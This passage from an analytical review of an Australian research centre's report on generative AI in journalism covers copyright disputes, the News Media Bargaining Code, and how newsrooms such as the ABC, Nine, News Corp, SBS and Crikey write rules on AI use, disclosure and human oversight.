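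The ROSS ruling gives publishers an argument but does not settle their cases. ROSS lost after copying a company's work to compete with that company, and an AI search engine that answers a question from a news article may be competing with the article. Publishers therefore have a stronger case against retrieval-augmented generation than against training. Dow Jones, a News Corp company, is making this kind of claim against Perplexity. The US Copyright Office also said in 2025 that a system that only shortens retrieved articles is unlikely to transform them.

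Australia has no general fair use rule. Its fair dealing exceptions cover only particular purposes, such as research, criticism and news reporting, and it is uncertain whether any covers AI training. Technology companies wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy works for computer analysis without permission. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled this out in October 2025.

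That was a limited win for publishers, because Australian copyright law applies to copying in Australia and the largest AI companies do most of their training elsewhere. Copyright also protects a story's wording, not the facts in it. In 2009 the High Court decided that the company IceTV had not infringed Nine's copyright by using programme times and titles from Nine's television schedules. A chatbot that restates the facts of an exclusive report in new words could draw readers away from the newspaper without breaking copyright law.

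This is why some in the industry want to extend the News Media Bargaining Code to AI companies. The code lets the government designate a digital platform, which must then negotiate payments with news businesses. If they can't agree, an arbitrator chooses between their final offers. Parliament passed the code in 2021, not 2023 as Attard and colleagues write. The government has never designated a platform. Google and Meta made deals with publishers to avoid designation, and Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

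A platform can also avoid the code by removing news from its service. To close that gap, the government announced a News Bargaining Incentive in December 2024. Large platforms would pay a charge whether or not they carried news, and could reduce it by making deals with publishers. As announced, the scheme applied to search and social media services with more than A$250 million in Australian revenue. It would therefore cover Google but not a company that offered only a chatbot, unless the government classed chatbots as search engines. Attard and colleagues also report a worry that pressure from the United States could defeat any attempt to make AI companies pay.

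## Editorial guidelines and what the Centre recommends

Publishers have little control over what AI companies do with their stories, but they can decide how their own journalists use AI. In 2023, few newsrooms in the Centre's first study had finished writing rules for using AI, partly because they weren't yet sure what the risks were. By late 2024, most newsrooms in the second study had formal internal guidelines.

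The *Guardian* was the first news outlet in Australia to publish guidelines, through its British parent company in June 2023. Attard and colleagues count at least nine organisations that have followed. The ABC published broad principles and a detailed guidance note, while Southern Cross Austereo's AI policy is one paragraph long. Other companies keep their guidelines private. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), reports that Seven West Media has developed guidelines, but Attard and colleagues do not name Seven among the organisations that have published theirs.

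In most organisations a working group of editors, lawyers and product staff wrote the rules. At the newswire AAP, the group's draft went to the executives, then to a risk committee, back to the executives and back to the group before staff saw it.

### What five newsrooms allow

The ABC's rules depend on whether a use of AI is significant or incidental. A use is significant if it affects something relevant or essential to the audience's understanding of the content, and incidental if it has little effect on that understanding, such as when AI is used as a production tool.

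Under the ABC's 2024 guidance note, news staff should refer every use of AI to an editorial manager, and only the Director, News, can approve publishing or broadcasting content created with AI. Staff in the Content division have to refer only significant uses. The note treats voice cloning as inappropriate in news, though a documentary maker might clone a voice with the right permissions.

| Organisation | AI in published work | Who approves it | What the audience is told |
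|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Significant use is unlikely to be appropriate in news | Director, News, for the news division | Significant uses, in the credits or on a web page if necessary |
| Nine's newspapers | No AI-written stories; photo-realistic images only if AI is the point of the story | The editor | A label on AI-generated material, nothing for assistive use |
| News Corp Australia | Allowed after review | An authorised editor or editorial manager | No rule |
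| SBS | AI assists and people stay in control | No public details | A general promise of transparency, especially in news |
| *Crikey* | No AI-created content | Nobody | Not applicable |

*Crikey*, an online news site, considers AI-made content a threat to journalistic integrity and to its own voice. It has admitted that it "fiddled with" image generation and the odd block of text as a test.

News Corp's rules are part of its editorial code of conduct and mostly deal with legal risk. Staff must consider defamation, contempt, copyright and privacy law, and should seek advice before uploading personal data or the company's own content to an AI system. It is strange that such a detailed code does not cover telling readers about the use of AI.

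### A weather bulletin and a headline

These rules can work very differently. Suppose, for example, that a newsroom wants to broadcast a local forecast scripted by AI and read by a synthetic voice, like the one the ABC piloted.

At the ABC, a weather bulletin read by a synthetic voice would probably be a significant use of AI, because the voice is all the listener hears. If the news division made the bulletin, it would need the director's approval even if someone argued that the voice doesn't affect anyone's understanding of the temperature. The director would presumably approve the service once, not every forecast. The ABC would have to tell listeners about the AI and couldn't use a clone of a newsreader's voice.

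Nine's guidelines are for newspapers, but a newspaper could put the same audio on its website. Since Nine doesn't let AI write stories, someone would have to decide whether a ten-second forecast is a story. If it isn't, the editor could approve it, but a person would have to check each script and Nine would have to label the audio, while *Crikey* couldn't run it in either case.

If a reporter asks AI for five headlines, reads them and writes a sixth, the ABC would probably call this incidental and not require disclosure, although a news reporter would still have to refer it to a manager. If the reporter uses one of the five unchanged, it seems to count as content created with AI, which needs approval from the director of news. The ABC is very unlikely to want its director to approve individual headlines.

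Nine explicitly lets journalists use AI to suggest headlines. A person must check the suggestion, and Nine doesn't require journalists to tell readers they used AI. But a suggested headline published unchanged is also AI-generated text, which Nine promises to label. *Crikey*'s ban would presumably stop a reporter from publishing the AI's wording, and the site doesn't encourage using AI for ideas either.

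The forecast is the easier case, even though it uses much more AI, because it was clearly made by a machine. The guidelines are least clear about how much a journalist has to change AI-written text before it counts as the journalist's own.

### Changes in 2026

The ABC has since updated its editorial guidelines, according to *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026) from the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU), an association of broadcasters. The approval steps above come from the 2024 guidance note, so their details may have changed.

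The ABC has also chosen Anthropic's Claude as its main AI platform, starting with a pilot of 100 employees. It is testing tools that help turn regional radio bulletins into online articles, with several layers of human checks. This is a change from the 2024 interviews, in which the ABC's Craig McCosker told Attard and colleagues that the broadcaster shouldn't risk putting AI content in front of its audience. By then, the ABC had already shelved a plan to turn articles into radio scripts.

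In June 2026 the ABC's managers told staff that public broadcasters now had to decide how to use AI, not whether to use it, Cyber Daily reported. The journalists' union said management had refused to agree not to replace staff with AI. The University of Sydney's *ABC will trial using AI for journalism* argues that AI can take over routine production and leave journalists more time for quality and for their audiences. That depends on how management uses the time saved, which none of the editorial guidelines address.

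Nine Publishing may have loosened its AI guidelines slightly. An undated copy allows journalists to use AI to suggest "key point summaries", a use not mentioned in the wording that Attard and colleagues quoted in 2025. Both versions have the same ban on AI-written stories.

### What the guidelines have in common

Attard and colleagues collected extracts from other organisations' guidelines, both Australian and foreign, and sorted them by subject. This collection is the closest they come to the "common principles" in their subtitle, but it is not a code that the Centre drafted.

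The most basic principle is that existing journalistic standards still apply. A story has to be accurate, fair and independent whatever tools the reporter used. Greg Robinson, AAP's chief technology officer, thought this gave journalism a head start over other industries, because a newsroom with good editorial policies doesn't need to make a big deal of its AI policy.

Almost everyone also requires human oversight, in which a person checks AI output and takes responsibility for it before it is used, but some requirements are stricter than others. The Norwegian newspaper *VG* requires manual approval of all generative AI material before publication. ANP, a Dutch news agency, describes its production chain as going from human to machine to human. Thomson Reuters promises only to "strive to maintain meaningful human involvement", a commitment that would be hard to breach.

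Accountability means a newsroom knows who is responsible when something goes wrong. At the BBC, a senior editorial figure must be responsible for each use of AI for as long as it continues. In most guidelines, transparency means telling the audience about AI-generated content. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders developed with 16 partner organisations, goes further and asks news outlets to keep a public record of every AI system they use.

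Many newsrooms also restrict particular uses. The BBC doesn't use generative AI to create news directly unless AI is the subject, and Brazil's Globo doesn't let it write opinion pieces. Nine restricts what confidential material its journalists can put into outside AI platforms, but lets them use unpublished stories in closed internal systems.

Testing gets less attention. The ABC has a process for comparing a trial's outcome with the risks staff predicted. The publisher Mediahuis promises to check its data regularly for accuracy and bias, and the Paris Charter calls for independent evaluation of AI systems.

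This much agreement doesn't show that the principles work, though they may well be right. Most of the guidelines in the academic studies came from Europe and North America, and newsrooms read one another's guidelines. Matt Brown of the ABC looked for a global best-practice benchmark, and the journalism institute Poynter and the Thomson Reuters Foundation have both published starter kits for newsrooms to adapt.

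### Where the guidelines fall short

Kim Björn Becker, Felix Simon and Christopher Crum compared AI policies from 52 news organisations. They found that commercial media often had more detailed rules on transparency and oversight, while public broadcasters put more emphasis on human control over algorithms. The Centre's 2023 report cites an early version of their study, which a journal published in 2025. According to Attard and colleagues, this and similar studies also found that many guidelines lacked clear ways to enforce the rules or hold anyone accountable.

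The studies don't cover guidelines released in late 2024 and 2025, including Nine's. The Australian newsrooms don't fit the pattern on transparency. Of the four in the table that don't ban AI content, the ABC, a public broadcaster, and Nine, a commercial publisher, explain what they will disclose. SBS, the other public broadcaster, makes a general promise of transparency, and News Corp has no rule on disclosure.

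Compliance is harder to judge from outside. SBS has an independent ombudsman who investigates complaints that content has breached its code of practice. That is useful if AI introduces an error, but nobody will complain about accurate AI-written text if they think a journalist wrote it. Nine has an AI oversight committee, and the women's website Mamamia has promised periodic audits.

In a survey by Nicholas Diakopoulos and colleagues (2024), 42.3 per cent of respondents said guidelines were too vague to help and wanted more practical direction on what they could and couldn't do. Many newsrooms also have no policy. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's survey, only 13 per cent of journalists reported an official one, although most used AI.

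A detailed policy can also fail to cover the newsroom where a mistake happens. Nine's published guidelines cover its newspapers, so even if they had existed at the time, they wouldn't have applied to the television bulletin that showed an altered photograph of Georgie Purcell. The alteration came from an AI feature in Photoshop, and staff may not think of AI rules when they use software they have had for years.

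Attard and colleagues think some vagueness is unavoidable unless a newsroom bans audience-facing AI. Even then, if journalists use AI behind the scenes, some of its output will probably end up in published work. They consider a complete ban on journalists using AI "a lost cause".

### Do labels reduce trust?

Newsrooms promise transparency largely to protect the audience's trust, but Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon (2024) found that people tend to trust content less when it is labelled as AI-produced. Listing the sources used to generate the content reduced this effect.

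This gives newsrooms a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because an outlet that labels its AI content could lose trust to a competitor that uses the same tools without saying so.

Trust aside, newsrooms have good reason to disclose that AI wrote a story if knowing this would change how people judge it. Secrecy also has risks. The Australian Radio Network broadcast a hip-hop show for about six months before revealing that its presenter, Thy, was AI and had the cloned voice of an employee. Some people objected to the secrecy, even though Thy didn't read the news.

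A more informative label might also solve part of the problem. Amy Mitchell, director of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, an American research group, said the labels that backfired in experiments were mostly standard ones stating only whether AI was used. The *Wall Street Journal* adds a short note to its AI summaries saying that an editor has checked them. A newsroom with an AI weather bulletin could name the source of the forecast, and Toff and Simon's result suggests that this would help.

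### Does a person have to check everything?

Naja Nielsen, media director of the Swedish public broadcaster SVT, thinks newsrooms need to be braver. On the *Newsroom Robots* podcast in 2025, Nielsen argued that requiring a human in every interaction with AI would stop newsrooms from benefiting from the technology and do little about its known problems.

Weather forecasts illustrate Nielsen's point well. Checking a ten-second script takes about as long as reading it on air, so the newsroom saves only the work of recording. The checker may also miss errors. If one script in 1,000 gives the wrong temperature, someone who checks 99 scripts a day would come across an error about once every ten days, and might well have stopped paying attention by then. A simple program that compares each script with the data feed would be quicker and probably more reliable.

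The argument is much weaker for work that involves judgement. The *Los Angeles Times* let its Insights tool add opposing views to columns without an editor's check, and no one could have used a data feed to check whether those views were fair. Attard and colleagues think "oversight" is too passive a word, because correcting AI output is often as much work for editors as doing the job without AI.

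A sensible rule would require people to check every item that involves judgement, but only the system and a sample of its output when the content is routine data. The ABC could fit this into its distinction between significant and incidental uses. Nine would have to give up its general principle that "there must always be a human between any AI tool and our audience."

Nielsen also has a point because a human check can be a formality, as News Corp's 3,000 local stories a week suggest.

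### The Centre's own advice

The Centre's 2023 report suggested that the industry align its definitions and share verification tools and training, but it didn't include a code. Agreeing on definitions would be useful because the ABC separates significant from incidental use of AI, while Nine separates AI-generated from assistive use, so the absence of a label on a story can mean different things at each outlet.

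The advice in the 2025 report's final chapter is mostly tentative and mostly for newsrooms. The report doesn't contain a finished set of principles or a list of recommendations, despite its subtitle. Attard and colleagues think the crucial step is turning principles into practice. They see "some value" in similar outlets developing practices together, since a regional newspaper and a national broadcaster have different needs. They also suggest testing ideas in a closed trial before trying them on the public.

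The Centre's researchers ask whether Australian newsrooms are too cautious about generative AI, and clearly suspect that some are. They point to low-risk uses overseas, such as audio versions of articles, but do not tell newsrooms to adopt them.

Cooperation between newsrooms won't be easy. The ten biggest networks own 43 per cent of Australia's news brands, and companies that compete this closely don't like to share what they learn. Someone at the *Newcastle Herald* called the situation "a bit Hunger Games", but thought sharing would be worthwhile.

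The chapter sets out five principles for technology companies from *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, a campaign by the European Broadcasting Union and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, and adds no demands of the Centre's own. Under these principles, AI companies should get permission before using news content, recognise its value fairly, make the original source visible, draw on a range of news outlets and enter formal talks with publishers about standards. Attard and colleagues are sympathetic and describe AI companies as "essentially freeriding" on news, but they don't explain what should happen if the companies refuse.

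The Centre doesn't recommend a particular law to the government either. It reports the union's call for an AI Act and others' calls to extend the News Media Bargaining Code to AI companies. Brown told the Centre that it might take regulation to build transparency and accountability into AI products. Anna Draffin, former chief executive of the Public Interest Journalism Initiative, wanted the government to do some of the vetting of AI tools, which would especially help newsrooms that can't afford to do it themselves.
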